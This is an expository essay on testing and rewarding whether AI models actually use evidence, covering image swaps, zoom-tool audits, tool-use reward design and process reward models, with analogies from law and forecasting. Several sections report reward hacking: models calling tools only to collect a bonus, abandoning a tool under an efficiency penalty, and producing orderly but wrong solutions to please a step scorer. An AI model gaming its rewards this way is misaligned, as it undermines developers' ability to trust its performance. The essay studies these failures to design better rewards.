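A tester can also replace an image instead of removing it. This avoids some of the trouble with refusals, because the model still has an image to examine. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used swaps to study whether rewarding correct answers makes a model depend less on images. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model. One had no medical training. The other two had been trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, one on medical questions without images and the other on questions with images. Each version answered 400 medical questions three times, once with the correct image, once with a plain gray one and once with a random image from the same benchmark.

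| Version | Accuracy with the correct image | Accuracy lost with a random image (points) | Answers that changed with a random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 12.7 | 48.2% |
| Trained without images | 56.2% | 10.5 | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 10.0 | 39.8% |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that this training improved accuracy but weakened dependence on the image. The version trained with images did change its answers less often, but its score on the other measure fell by less than 3 points, well within sampling error for 400 questions. The version trained without images doesn't fit the conclusion, since it was no more accurate than the original and changed its answers slightly more often.

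A changed answer can go from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong answer to another, and the researchers' figures show how much each kind of change contributed to the drop from 48.2% to 39.8%. Of the 8.4 points, 3.6 came from fewer cases where the correct image had made the difference between right and wrong, 4.1 from fewer switches between two wrong answers, and 0.7 from fewer cases where the random image had helped. So less than half of the drop represents a loss of useful dependence on the image.

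The two measures can move in opposite directions. On VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, the drop in accuracy with a random image grew from 9 to 17 points after training with images, which suggests that the model depended more on the image. But the share of answers that changed fell from 43% to 29%. On PathVQA, a set of questions about tissue slides, the version trained without images scored 65% with random images and 56% with the correct ones. This difference is unreliable because there were only 100 questions and its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

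An unchanged answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because different images can have the same correct answer. Zafar and colleagues treat a model that changes fewer than half its answers as largely insensitive to the image, and say that the version trained with images ignored the image entirely in 60.2% of its answers. But on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally common, even a model that read images perfectly would change only half its answers after a random swap. If a tester in the clinic gave each patient another patient's result at random, the model that follows the test would change its answer only 24% of the time, even though it uses nothing but the test, because 86% of all results are positive.

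The same problem affects the study's measure of "hallucinated visual reasoning," which counts responses that describe something in the image but give the same answer after the image is swapped. These made up 38% to 43% of all responses. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an August 2026 account of the same study, presents this as a share of the visual claims, but the measure is defined as a share of all responses. For the version trained with images, 61% of responses with a visual claim kept the same answer. Some of those claims may have accurately described images that happened to support the same answer.

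In a more convincing example from the study, the researchers asked whether the liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The version trained with images declined to judge, while the version trained without them wrote that a chest X-ray was unsuitable for examining the liver, then concluded that the liver looked normal. Cohere Labs describes this kind of failure as "sounding right while seeing nothing," but the model had correctly identified the image. It failed because what it wrote about the image had no effect on its answer.

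### Corrupting one step at a time

A model that uses tools may receive evidence several times before it answers, so testers can corrupt all of it or a single piece. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, audited six open models that can zoom in on part of an image. They ran three interventions:

1. They took the zoom tool away and compared accuracy with and without it.
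2. They let the model use the tool but replaced every close-up with one of the same size from a random part of the image.
3. They replaced a single close-up, kept everything before it the same, and measured how the model's probabilities changed.

For the third intervention, they calculated the gap between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most probable wrong answer. The value of a close-up is then

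visual evidence gain = gap after the real close-up − gap after a random one

Subtracting the effect of the random close-up matters because calling the tool can itself make a model more confident. For one model, DeepEyes, a random close-up increased the gap by 0.36 on average, and the real one by 0.41. Only the difference of 0.05 came from what the close-up showed, so comparing the model's confidence before and after each call would greatly overstate how much the tool helped.

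The table shows the results for three models on V*, a set of questions about small details in large pictures. "Almost no effect" means a gain between −0.01 and 0.01.

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 83.3% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Accuracy with the tool | 83.3% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy with every close-up replaced | 83.8% | 23.6% | 30.4% |
| Calls with almost no effect | 81% | 29% | 56% |
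| Calls made when the gap was already above 0.95 | 37% | 21% | 64% |

DeepEyes was as accurate with random close-ups as with real ones, so its zooming achieved nothing on this test. The accuracy of Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B fell sharply, so a tester who looked only for robustness would have preferred DeepEyes. In their reasoning, these two models often wrote that the close-up didn't match the request. They then asked for another one until they reached the limit on calls, which happened in 85% of Mini-o3's attempts and 59% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. When the researchers required an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal. The drop was therefore partly a failure to stop, but it also shows that both models were examining what the tool returned.

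The last row of the table helps to explain why some calls had no effect. Qwen3-VL-8B was usually almost certain of the correct answer before it zoomed in, so the close-up had little left to add. When it was not yet certain, the average gain was 0.55. DeepEyes is different. Even if all of its nearly certain calls had almost no effect, at least 44% of its calls had almost no effect when it was *not* yet certain of the correct answer. (It may have been certain of a wrong one, which the gap counts as uncertainty.)

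The researchers' classification obscures this difference. They labeled an attempt "calling without looking" if the model was nearly certain before its first call or if none of its close-ups noticeably helped. This category includes 73% of DeepEyes's attempts and 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. But Qwen3-VL-8B had already seen the whole picture before it zoomed in, so a close-up that didn't help was inefficient, but it doesn't mean that the answer came from a prior.

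The model's stated reasoning gave a modest clue to whether it had used the evidence. The model had already written down its final answer before the first tool call in about 58% of the attempts classed as calling without looking, compared with about 28% of the attempts where the tool was useful and the model stopped in time. A judge who relied on this sign would get many cases wrong.

The third intervention requires knowing the correct answer and having access to the model's probabilities, which companies often keep private. The first two require only control over the tool.

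### Ignoring the evidence or agreeing with it

In all of these tests, a model whose answer stays the same after the evidence changes may have ignored the evidence, or it may have read it but had a strong prior that outweighed it. A penalty based on swapped test results would therefore also apply to the clinic's Bayesian model, whose answer is always yes.

For a patient who has the disease, the model that uses the test result has a gap between its probabilities for the right and wrong answers of 0.99 after a positive result and 0.36 after a negative one. The always-yes model's gap is the same after either result, so a tester who can see the probabilities can tell the two models apart.

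With a stronger prior, though, this signal shrinks. If 99.9% of patients had the disease, the same swap would change the Bayesian's gap by less than 0.02. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing log odds. With likelihood ratios of 9 and 1/9, the swap changes the log odds by log(81), or 4.4, whatever the prior. If a model ignores the test, the change is zero. CIPO, the training method described earlier that masks retrieved text, also compares log-probabilities. Such comparisons work only if the model's probabilities are meaningful near 0 or 1, which may not be the case.

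If only the answers are available, the tester needs cases where the evidence contradicts the prior strongly enough to overturn it. In the clinic, one negative result isn't strong enough, but two independent ones are:

| Model | Positive result | One negative result | Two negative results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows the tests | Yes | No | No |
| Applies Bayes' rule | Yes | Yes | No |

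The last column separates the model that ignores the tests from the other two, and the middle column separates the model that weighs the evidence from the one that accepts any claim it is given. A tester who used only strong conflicts would give both of these models full marks, even though the second would also accept a planted falsehood, like the copied claims in the EchoSpec experiments.

The stress tests that Topol co-wrote included a conflict of this kind. The researchers replaced an image with one that supported a different option and left the text unchanged. According to the preprint, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers treat the drop as a sign that the models relied on learned associations instead of interpreting the image. That is a fair reading of the failures, but if GPT-5 had ignored the images, nothing would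 have led it to pick the newly correct option about half the time. Most models in ToolFailBench, described earlier, also followed a tool's result when it conflicted with their memory, at least on short tasks and when they called the tool.

A model may treat artificial conflicts differently from ordinary cases. An image that doesn't fit the patient's history can look like a filing error, and a careful doctor might also hesitate to trust it. Real conflicts avoid this problem but are rarer. Only about 50 of the clinic's 1,000 patients would get two negative results. Answering yes for all of them would be right about 10 times, and answering no about 40 times. On these patients, an ordinary accuracy score favors models that use the evidence, so the tester doesn't have to find out how they reached their answers.

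## What models learn when the use of evidence is rewarded

A good test of whether a model uses the evidence can be a bad reward, because a model rewarded for scoring well may learn to do so without using the evidence.

Suppose the clinic's developer gives 1 point for a correct diagnosis and 0.1 for opening the test result. A model that follows the test earns 1,000 points per 1,000 patients, while one that opens every result but answers yes for every patient earns 1,050. The bonus teaches the second model to open the results without changing its diagnoses.

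### Bonuses for calling a tool

DeepEyes, the model that was just as accurate with random close-ups as with real ones, learned to zoom under a reward of this kind, a bonus whenever it called the tool and answered correctly. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge whether any of the model's close-ups showed an object the question asked about. On V*, the questions about small details in large pictures, at least one close-up did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner, a similar model. Hou and colleagues suspect that the models often guessed from cues such as the answer options. The data don't establish this, because both models could also see the whole picture and may have found the answers there.

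They then trained their own model, CodeV, which has 7 billion parameters, with a reward for what each tool call returned:

reward = weight × correctness of the answer + smaller weight × average score of the tool's outputs

A larger model scored each output by whether it helped answer the question. It was given only the question and the output, because early attempts to judge the smaller model's code and written thoughts were unreliable and expensive. On tasks that didn't require searching a picture, the tool score stayed near zero unless the smaller model misused the tool.

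The table compares CodeV with DeepEyes on V* and on HR-Bench 8K, a set of questions about very high-resolution pictures.

| | DeepEyes | CodeV |
|---|---|---|
| V*: correct answers | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| V*: correct, with a close-up of a relevant object | 49.7% | 68.0% |
| HR-Bench 8K: correct answers | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| HR-Bench 8K: correct, with a close-up of a relevant object | 6.7% | 13.3% |

CodeV therefore learned to zoom in on the right place more often, which is what the reward measured, but most of its answers didn't require the close-ups. When Hou and colleagues replaced every close-up on V* with a random one, CodeV changed what it did next in 44.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% for DeepEyes. But it changed its final answer in only 8.9% of cases, compared with 5.2% for DeepEyes. CodeV often detected that something was wrong and reached the same answer without the tool, which is reasonable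 for a model that still has the original picture.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, replaced the flat bonus with the share of calls that helped:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

Useless calls lower the reward. An answer with one helpful call gets the full reward of 1, while an answer with one helpful call and three useless ones gets 0.25. The model judged whether each of its own calls was helpful and received the verdict before continuing, so it could try again if a close-up had missed the object.

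A model that grades itself might learn to be lenient, so the researchers had a much larger model check the results. Of the correct answers on HR-Bench 8K that came with a close-up, 53.1% had a helpful one, compared with only 9.8% when the researchers trained the model without scaling the reward by helpfulness. Average accuracy on the three picture-search benchmarks changed far less, from 78.1% to 79.4%.

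Two other experiments by Wang and colleagues show how much the effects of such rewards depend on their details. Giving the tool reward too much weight made answers less accurate, because the model favored tool calls that the judge would rate highly over correct answers. When the model received the tool reward only for correct answers, up to 18% of its code failed to run during training, and it eventually stopped using the tool.

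It is less clear that a flat bonus makes models call tools more and more often. Wang and colleagues themselves found that DeepEyes averages 1.0 call per question on all three benchmarks, as expected if one call is enough to earn the bonus. They also count 3.2 calls per question for CodeV on the 4K version of HR-Bench, but Hou and colleagues report that CodeV made three or more calls in at most 1% of cases.

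### A reward that taught a model never to look

Developers may penalize tool calls to discourage pointless ones, but the penalty can teach a model to avoid the tool entirely. ScienceOne AI describes such a case in *S1-VL* (2026), its report on a 32-billion-parameter model that answers scientific questions and can write code to crop or enhance images. The model learned never to call the tool under a reward that gave a weight of 0.5 to the correct answer, 0.3 to consistency and 0.2 to efficient use of the tool. It got full marks for efficiency if it called the tool once or not at all, and fewer marks for each further call.

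The consistency score helps to explain why. Half of it depended on whether the answer followed from the written reasoning, and half on whether the last crop contained enough information to answer the question. A model that made no crop couldn't fail the second check. If such a model was judged on its reasoning alone, as the report implies, correct and well-reasoned answers earned the following:

| | Original reward | Revised reward |
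|---|---|---|
| No tool call | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One useful crop | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One useless crop | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Under the original reward, calling the cropping tool could lower the score of a correct answer but never raise it. The revised reward gave no efficiency marks for zero calls and added a bonus of 0.1 for making at least one. According to ScienceOne AI, this stopped the model from abandoning the tool. Accuracy on the 4K version of HR-Bench was 91.4% with this stage of training and 86.4% without it. But the revised reward also gives the model a small incentive to make pointless calls, because a useless crop earns 0.05 more than no crop.

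*S1-VL* also includes a remedy that doesn't rely on the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the developers looked for worked examples in which the image operations contributed little, then removed those operations and kept the reasoning. The training data therefore also included cases where the model didn't need the tool. When they left the operations in, the model called the tool too often and chose worse crops, and its accuracy on a set of medical questions was 51.4%, compared with 58.4% when they removed them.

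### A reward for changing the answer

If a model's answer changes when the evidence does, the model has used the evidence, so one might reward changes. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter "Proposer" to suggest hypothetical changes to a case, such as a higher blood pressure. A second model, the "Solver," which they did not train, read the suggestion and then reconsidered its answer about the real case. In an early version, the Proposer earned a reward whenever the Solver changed its answer.

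Two pilot cases show the problem. In both, the patient survived and the Proposer suggested a higher blood pressure. In one case, the Solver's probability of death fell from 64% to 15%, which corrected its answer. In the other, it rose from 3% to 59%, which turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Both changes would earn the same reward. More generally,

change in accuracy = share of answers corrected − share of correct answers overturned

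but a reward for any change adds the two shares together. In the clinic, switching from "always yes" to the test would count as 140 successes per 1,000 patients, although 95 of those changes make a correct answer wrong. In Han and colleagues' early attempt, harmful changes canceled out the benefit of the corrections.

The repaired reward depended on whether the revised answer was correct. The Proposer also received a score for plausibility, for following the required format and for raising the Solver's probability of the true answer. If the revised answer was wrong, this score could lower the total reward but not raise it.

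The researchers tested the repaired reward on 10,471 cases in which the Solver had to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital. The Solver was right 73.7% of the time with a Proposer that had learned only from worked examples, and 84.2% of the time after further training with the repaired reward. But it barely improved at telling patients who died from those who survived (its AUC went from 0.754 to 0.755).

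F1 helps explain the gain. It combines the share of deaths a model catches with the share of its death predictions that are right, and it stayed at 0.372. If it was calculated for deaths in the usual way, the figures imply that the Solver correctly predicted about 820 deaths before this training and 490 afterwards, while false alarms fell by about 1,400. Only about one patient in ten died, so predicting survival more often raised accuracy. The repair removed the reward for harmful changes, but the answers moved toward the base rate.

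### Scores for reasoning steps

Developers can also reward each step of a model's reasoning, usually by training a second model to score the steps. In the early mathematics experiments, such a model chose the best of many finished solutions. Using its scores as a training reward is riskier because the scoring model makes mistakes, and training reinforces any habit it scores too highly, including habits unrelated to being right.

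*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) shows this happening in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward was the product of the step scores in each mathematics solution. The scores rose quickly during training, but correctness hardly improved. The model wrote long, orderly solutions with labeled steps and wrong answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, it got 31% right, compared with 71% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

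The solutions averaged 0.51 from the scoring model used in training but only 0.03 from a second scoring model that had played no part in it. Solutions from a model trained with VeriGate, the researchers' own method, averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. Under 2% of each trained model's answers were correct in this comparison, so the difference in scores did not come from a difference in correctness.

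VeriGate limits when step scores can affect training. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the answers.

1. If some answers are right and some are wrong, only correctness counts.
2. If all the answers are right, the attempts provide no training signal.
3. If all the answers are wrong, the step scores determine which parts of the attempts to reinforce.

The step scores thus provide a training signal where the answer reward does not. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of problems in one training set.

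The table gives this model's average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. VeriGate's own step credit adds up the scores of a step and all later steps, so a step gets more credit if good reasoning follows it.

| Use of step scores | At all times | Only when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The model averaged 24.8% when rewarded only for correct answers. Adding either kind of step score made it worse when the scores always counted, and better when they counted only if every answer was wrong. Deciding when to use the scores mattered more than how to combine them.

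The differences were much smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters. It averaged 40.9% with the product of step scores, 42.0% with the answer reward and 43.6% with VeriGate. The severe damage at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore be weak evidence about larger models.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a model can't exploit VeriGate through a habit that raises all the credits for a problem by the same amount, because VeriGate subtracts the problem's average credit from each step's credit and divides by the standard deviation. But the proof applies to credits, which are sums of scores, and longer solutions have more scores to sum, so a model might still benefit from writing more steps. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a ten-step solution gets a credit of 5, while the first step of a four-step solution gets 2.

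VeriGate could suit the clinic rather well, although the researchers tested it only on mathematics. If a model always answers yes, all its attempts are right for sick patients and all are wrong for healthy ones. The step scores would apply only to the 50 healthy patients, and would reward reading the test there if the scorer gave credit for it. Once the model answered no in some attempts, correctness would determine the reward. Nothing in the reward would then encourage the model to keep following the test for sick patients with a negative result, since "yes" is the correct answer for them.

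### What a model does and what it says

The clinic's developer could reward a model for opening the test result, for giving an answer that would have changed if the result had been different, or for writing that the result mattered. The third reward is the easiest to earn without using the evidence, because the model only has to write the claim.

Hou and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison. The table gives average accuracy on two groups of benchmarks.

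| Reward | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 51.2% | 67.5% |
| With a reward for consistency | 50.4% | 67.6% |
| With the score for tool outputs (CodeV) | 54.2% | 69.7% |

Rewarding tool calls for what they returned improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while rewarding consistency had almost no effect. RLVB's results are similar. Its small models improved when rewarded for acting on their stated beliefs, but not when rewarded only for stating them accurately. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalizing a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative about what the model does.

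Rewards for actions are harder to earn by merely claiming to use the evidence, but a model can still perform the actions without making real use of them, as DeepEyes did. Measured dependence on the evidence is harder to fake, because the developer controls what the model sees when the evidence changes. But this measure also counts harmful influence. Rewarding any change of answer led to this problem, and so did using CIPO's evidence score as the only reward, which made models rely more on irrelevant text. In both cases, the fix was to combine the dependence measure with a check on the answer.

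### People who answer for their process or their results

Psychologists have run similar experiments on people. People under *process accountability* expect to justify how they reached a judgment, while those under *outcome accountability* answer only for whether it was right. Later researchers cite experiments published by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates in 1996, in which participants judged other people's attitudes, as evidence that outcome accountability can discourage complex thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without telling the batter what to do.

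Later results were more mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people combined several cues into a judgment. Process accountability consistently improved judgments on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones in which the cues had to be read in combination. The researchers suggest that it improves step-by-step analysis, which is less useful on the complex tasks. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports another set of experiments, which found no benefit.

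The largest of these experiments favors outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability, or to none, for a ten-month tournament. Participants answered up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities, wrote justifications and could revise their forecasts at any time.

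Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to help at first, because established guidelines protect people from common errors. They thought it would make people too attached to those guidelines over time, while people held accountable for outcomes would experiment and learn. They found long-term benefits from outcome accountability. Most earlier experiments lasted a single session, which left little time for such learning.

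*Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania thesis, found that accountability of either kind generally didn't improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse.

The forecasting result supports ordinary outcome rewards less than it may seem to. The forecasters gave probabilities, which the researchers scored with a version of the Brier score. That score can reward the use of evidence where a reward for correct yes-or-no answers does not. The people in these experiments also understood what the researchers wanted, whereas training reinforces whatever scored well. The experiments share a narrower lesson, which is that rules about process are most useful when somebody already knows which process works, and that they can prevent people from finding a better one.

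### Which rewards have held up

The rewards that have worked best so far check what a tool call returned and give more weight to the final answer. CodeV and FaithEyes used such rewards on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Both made close-ups more relevant without reducing accuracy, but CodeV's answers still seldom depended on them. VeriGate's conditional step scores improved accuracy at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but only in mathematics. CIPO combined measured dependence with correct answers, which also worked at 7 billion parameters.

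These rewards have not yet been tested under much optimization pressure. CodeV's reinforcement learning lasted only 200 updates, and longer training or a more capable model might expose weaknesses that these experiments did not. The largest model discussed here, S1-VL, has 32 billion parameters. It exploited its original reward by never using the tool, and its revised reward still gives a useless crop a higher score than no crop.

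## When a model should defer to the prior

How thoroughly a model should examine a case depends on how its answer will be used. Suppose the clinic's doctor treats every patient for whom the model says yes and sends the others home, both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the single test is the only evidence. No result would change the best answer, so the model should say yes for every patient, and reading the test would be wasted effort.

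The conclusion can change if one mistake is worse than the other or if more evidence is available. It also changes if the doctor already knows that 95% of the patients have the disease, because the model's yes then gives the doctor no new information.

### When looking is worth the cost

Taroni, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *The principle of total evidence reprised*, give forensic scientists a general rule for deciding whether to gather evidence. They calculate

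value of looking = lowest expected loss without looking − expected loss after looking and then choosing the best act

and recommend looking only if this value exceeds the cost. For the clinic's test, this gives the 0.13 of a wrong no per patient calculated earlier if a wrong yes is five times as bad as a wrong no, and nothing if the two are equally bad.

The formula also implies that evidence is never worth more than the expected loss without it, because even perfect evidence can't reduce the loss below zero. In the clinic, if all mistakes are equally bad, this limit is 0.05 wrong answers per patient. A model can therefore rule out a search whose burden exceeds the limit without knowing how good the evidence would be.

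Applying the rule one step at a time can mislead, because a test that is worth nothing alone can be valuable alongside a second, independent one. If the clinic tests everyone and retests the 140 who test negative, it uses 1,140 tests and gets 31 more correct answers than it would by always saying yes. That is worthwhile if running a test is less than about 0.027 times as bad as a wrong answer.

Using evidence that somebody has already gathered takes almost no effort. Taroni and colleagues describe a murder trial in Venice in which the court relied on a laboratory's report of the victim's DNA on a necklace from the defendant's flat, although nobody could exclude contamination. According to their account, the court did not consider other results it already had, including a fingermark in the victim's blood that didn't match the defendant. They use hypothetical numbers to illustrate how much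 such a finding could matter. If the odds of guilt are 9 to 1, and the finding is nine times as probable if the defendant is innocent as if the defendant is guilty, the odds fall to even. A court that ignored the finding would leave them at 9 to 1.

### High-stakes choices

In the experiments by Tafveez described earlier, models could inspect a safety report before launching a product. A failed launch lost 150 points. If a problem always makes the launch fail and inspection always catches it in time, inspecting is worth 150 points times the chance of a problem. At a 10% chance, a model should give up 10 points for the report but not 30. At a 70% chance, it should give up as many as 60.

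Inspection rates rose by at most 21 percentage points between those two probabilities. That looks too small under the rule, but the possible problems ranged from a mislabeled setting that affected nobody to a bias against a protected group, and a harmless problem gives no reason to inspect at any probability. If only the two more serious of the four levels would ruin a launch, the rule raises the inspection rate, averaged over the four prices, by 50 points for those levels and by nothing for the others, or 25 points overall. The models responded much more strongly to severity than to probability. When the likely problem was negligible, o3 inspected the report 15% of the time, compared with 89% when it was serious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 51% to 98%.

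The points leave out harm to other people, since a failed launch lost 150 points whatever the problem was. If a developer put the full harm of launching a biased medical system at 1,500 points, a 60-point inspection would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a problem exceeded 4%. By that standard, o3 was wrong to skip the report in 11% of the serious cases. Inspecting it would probably have helped, because every model that did so made the right decision in at least 88% of the cases that called for stopping the launch.

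### Counting the prior twice

A doctor who already knows the prevalence can be worse off after hearing a prior-driven answer. Suppose the doctor is 95% sure that a patient has the disease and asks the always-yes model. The doctor assumes that the model has examined the patient and is right 90% of the time for sick and healthy people alike. On hearing yes, the doctor multiplies the odds by 9, from 19:1 to 171:1, and becomes 99.4% sure. But the model would have said yes to anyone, so the probability is still 95%. Out of 1,000 such patients, the doctor would expect about 6 to be healthy when the actual number is about 50.

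The error can change the treatment. Suppose a needless operation does 50 times the harm of a missed diagnosis. The doctor should then operate if the probability of disease is 99.4%, but not if it is 95%. The answer is right for 95% of the 1,000 patients, but it leads the doctor to operate on all of them, which does harm equivalent to 2,500 missed diagnoses. Operating on none would mean 950 missed diagnoses.

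The Bayesian model's yes has the same problem, because the model also outputs yes for every patient. Its probabilities are more informative, but a doctor can misuse them too. After a negative result, the model's probability is 68%, which already includes the 95% base rate. If the doctor mistakes the 68% for the strength of the test result and combines it with the base rate again, the odds become about 40 to 1, or a probability of 97.6%.

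The model that follows the test is the least accurate of the three, but its yes or no passes on the test result. A doctor who knows the base rate and the test's error rates can combine them with that result to make a decision. If a wrong yes is five times as bad as a wrong no, this doctor's loss is 120 per 1,000 patients, compared with 250 for a doctor who hears only "yes" from either of the other models. Ranking models by accuracy therefore favors the wrong one for a user who already knows the prior. The 95% is still valuable to a user who doesn't know how common the disease is.

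*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) gives an example with the same odds. Bert holds 5 of the 100 tickets in a lottery. Alfred, who knows only that, tells Bert to throw the tickets away, saying "I know you are going to lose." Bert, who knew the odds when he bought the tickets, would naturally assume that Alfred had inside information, perhaps that somebody had rigged the draw. He has the same right to complain of being misled whether the tickets win or lose. Alfred could have said that Bert would very probably lose, which was true and would not have misled anyone.

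### How forensic scientists avoid the problem

Forensic scientists try to report the strength of their evidence and leave the probability of guilt to the court. Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, quotes an expert witness in an Irish case who put the chance that a random unrelated person would share the suspect's DNA profile at one in a thousand million. That figure is the probability of a match if such a person had left the sample. It does not include the other evidence in the case, which the court has to weigh.

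Mistaking such a figure for the probability of innocence is called the *prosecutor's fallacy*, and the Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Guide to Statistics and Probability for Advocates* (2019) includes a worked example. Thomson's example shows how large the mistake can be. A witness sees a killer with a combination of four unusual features that only one man in ten million has, and the defendant has all four. If there are a billion men in the world, about 100 of them fit the description. Without other evidence, the probability that the defendant is the killer is about 1%.

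Taroni and colleagues call the likelihood ratio the "value" of the evidence and its logarithm the "weight". The weights of independent findings add up. A court can combine a finding reported this way with any prior, without counting the examiner's prior a second time.

### When people copy each other's answers

Double counting gets worse when people answer in sequence and learn from each other's answers. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that everyone may soon ignore their own evidence, even if they all reason correctly.

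Suppose half of a clinic's patients have the disease, and five doctors assess the same patient in turn. Each runs an independent test that is right 90% of the time and hears the earlier doctors' answers but not their test results. A doctor whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own test.

| Doctor | Own test | Odds of disease before own test | Odds after own test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
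| 1 | Positive | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Positive | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Negative | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | Yes |
| 4 | Negative | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Negative | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | Yes |

The third doctor would have said yes after either result, so that answer gives the fourth doctor no information, and the same is true of every later answer. Together, the five tests give odds of 9 to 1 against disease. An outsider who mistook the five answers for five independent positive tests would calculate odds of 59,049 to 1 in favor.

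When 95% of patients have the disease, the cascade starts with the first doctor, because one negative result is never enough to change a doctor's answer. A hundred doctors with one test each would all say yes. A group of models that read each other's answers, or that share a prior, could agree for the same reason. Every doctor in the table gives the best answer available to them, but the group would do better if the doctors shared their test results.

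### Statistical evidence in court

Courts have long had to consider whether a high base rate is enough to decide a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a standard example in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. Any given spectator is therefore more likely than not to have sneaked in. That meets the usual civil standard of proof, yet few people think the organizers should win a lawsuit against a spectator on this figure alone.

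*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of a bus accident. In one, a witness identifies the bus as belonging to the Blue Bus Company, and such identifications are right 70% of the time. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. The probability that the bus belonged to Blue Bus is the same in both, but courts typically accept the witness's testimony and reject the market-share evidence.

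Thomson's explanation is causal. If the bus was blue, its color caused the witness to see a blue bus, whereas the market share has no such connection with the accident. In Thomson's main example, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at the same man. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet kills him. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 95%, which most judges in one survey would have accepted as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Thomson argues that a jury convicting Tice of murder on this basis would be right only by luck. On this account, statistics about a company's workforce can still be good evidence that it rejected an applicant because of race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the rejection.

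Enoch and colleagues rely instead on *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have called it blue, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. A prior-driven answer is never sensitive, because it would have been the same whatever the facts of the case. But the answer from the clinic's Bayesian model isn't sensitive either, since it would probably still have been yes if the patient had been healthy. Requiring sensitivity would therefore rule out some sound reasoning.

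Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose, for their children, between a legal system that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge and one that convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, more accurate system, and they consider preferring the first a kind of fetishism.

One argument against convicting people on statistical evidence is about incentives. Suppose John is deciding whether to buy a ticket for an event where 98% of the crowd has sneaked in. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict John whether or not he pays, so he may as well not pay. Convicting any one spectator would probably be correct, but a policy of convicting on such evidence removes the reason to obey the law.

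Other philosophers find both accounts inadequate. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* offers counterexamples to each and argues that both have the implausible implication that every wrongful conviction must be somebody's fault. Some argue that the company's market share has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a plaintiff could present it whatever the company had done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dahlman's reply that the ratio is well above 1 on plausible assumptions.

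Defenders of statistical evidence point out that courts already use it. Ross lists criminal convictions that relied on a DNA match alone, and *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* notes that courts commonly accept statistics in cases about harmful substances. Papineau (2019) argues in *The disvalue of knowledge* that a concern with knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistics. Even the witness's 70% depends on a base rate. If the witness is right about 70% of buses of either color, a bus the witness identifies as blue is 70% likely to belong to Blue Bus only if half the buses are blue. If 30% are blue, the probability is 50%.

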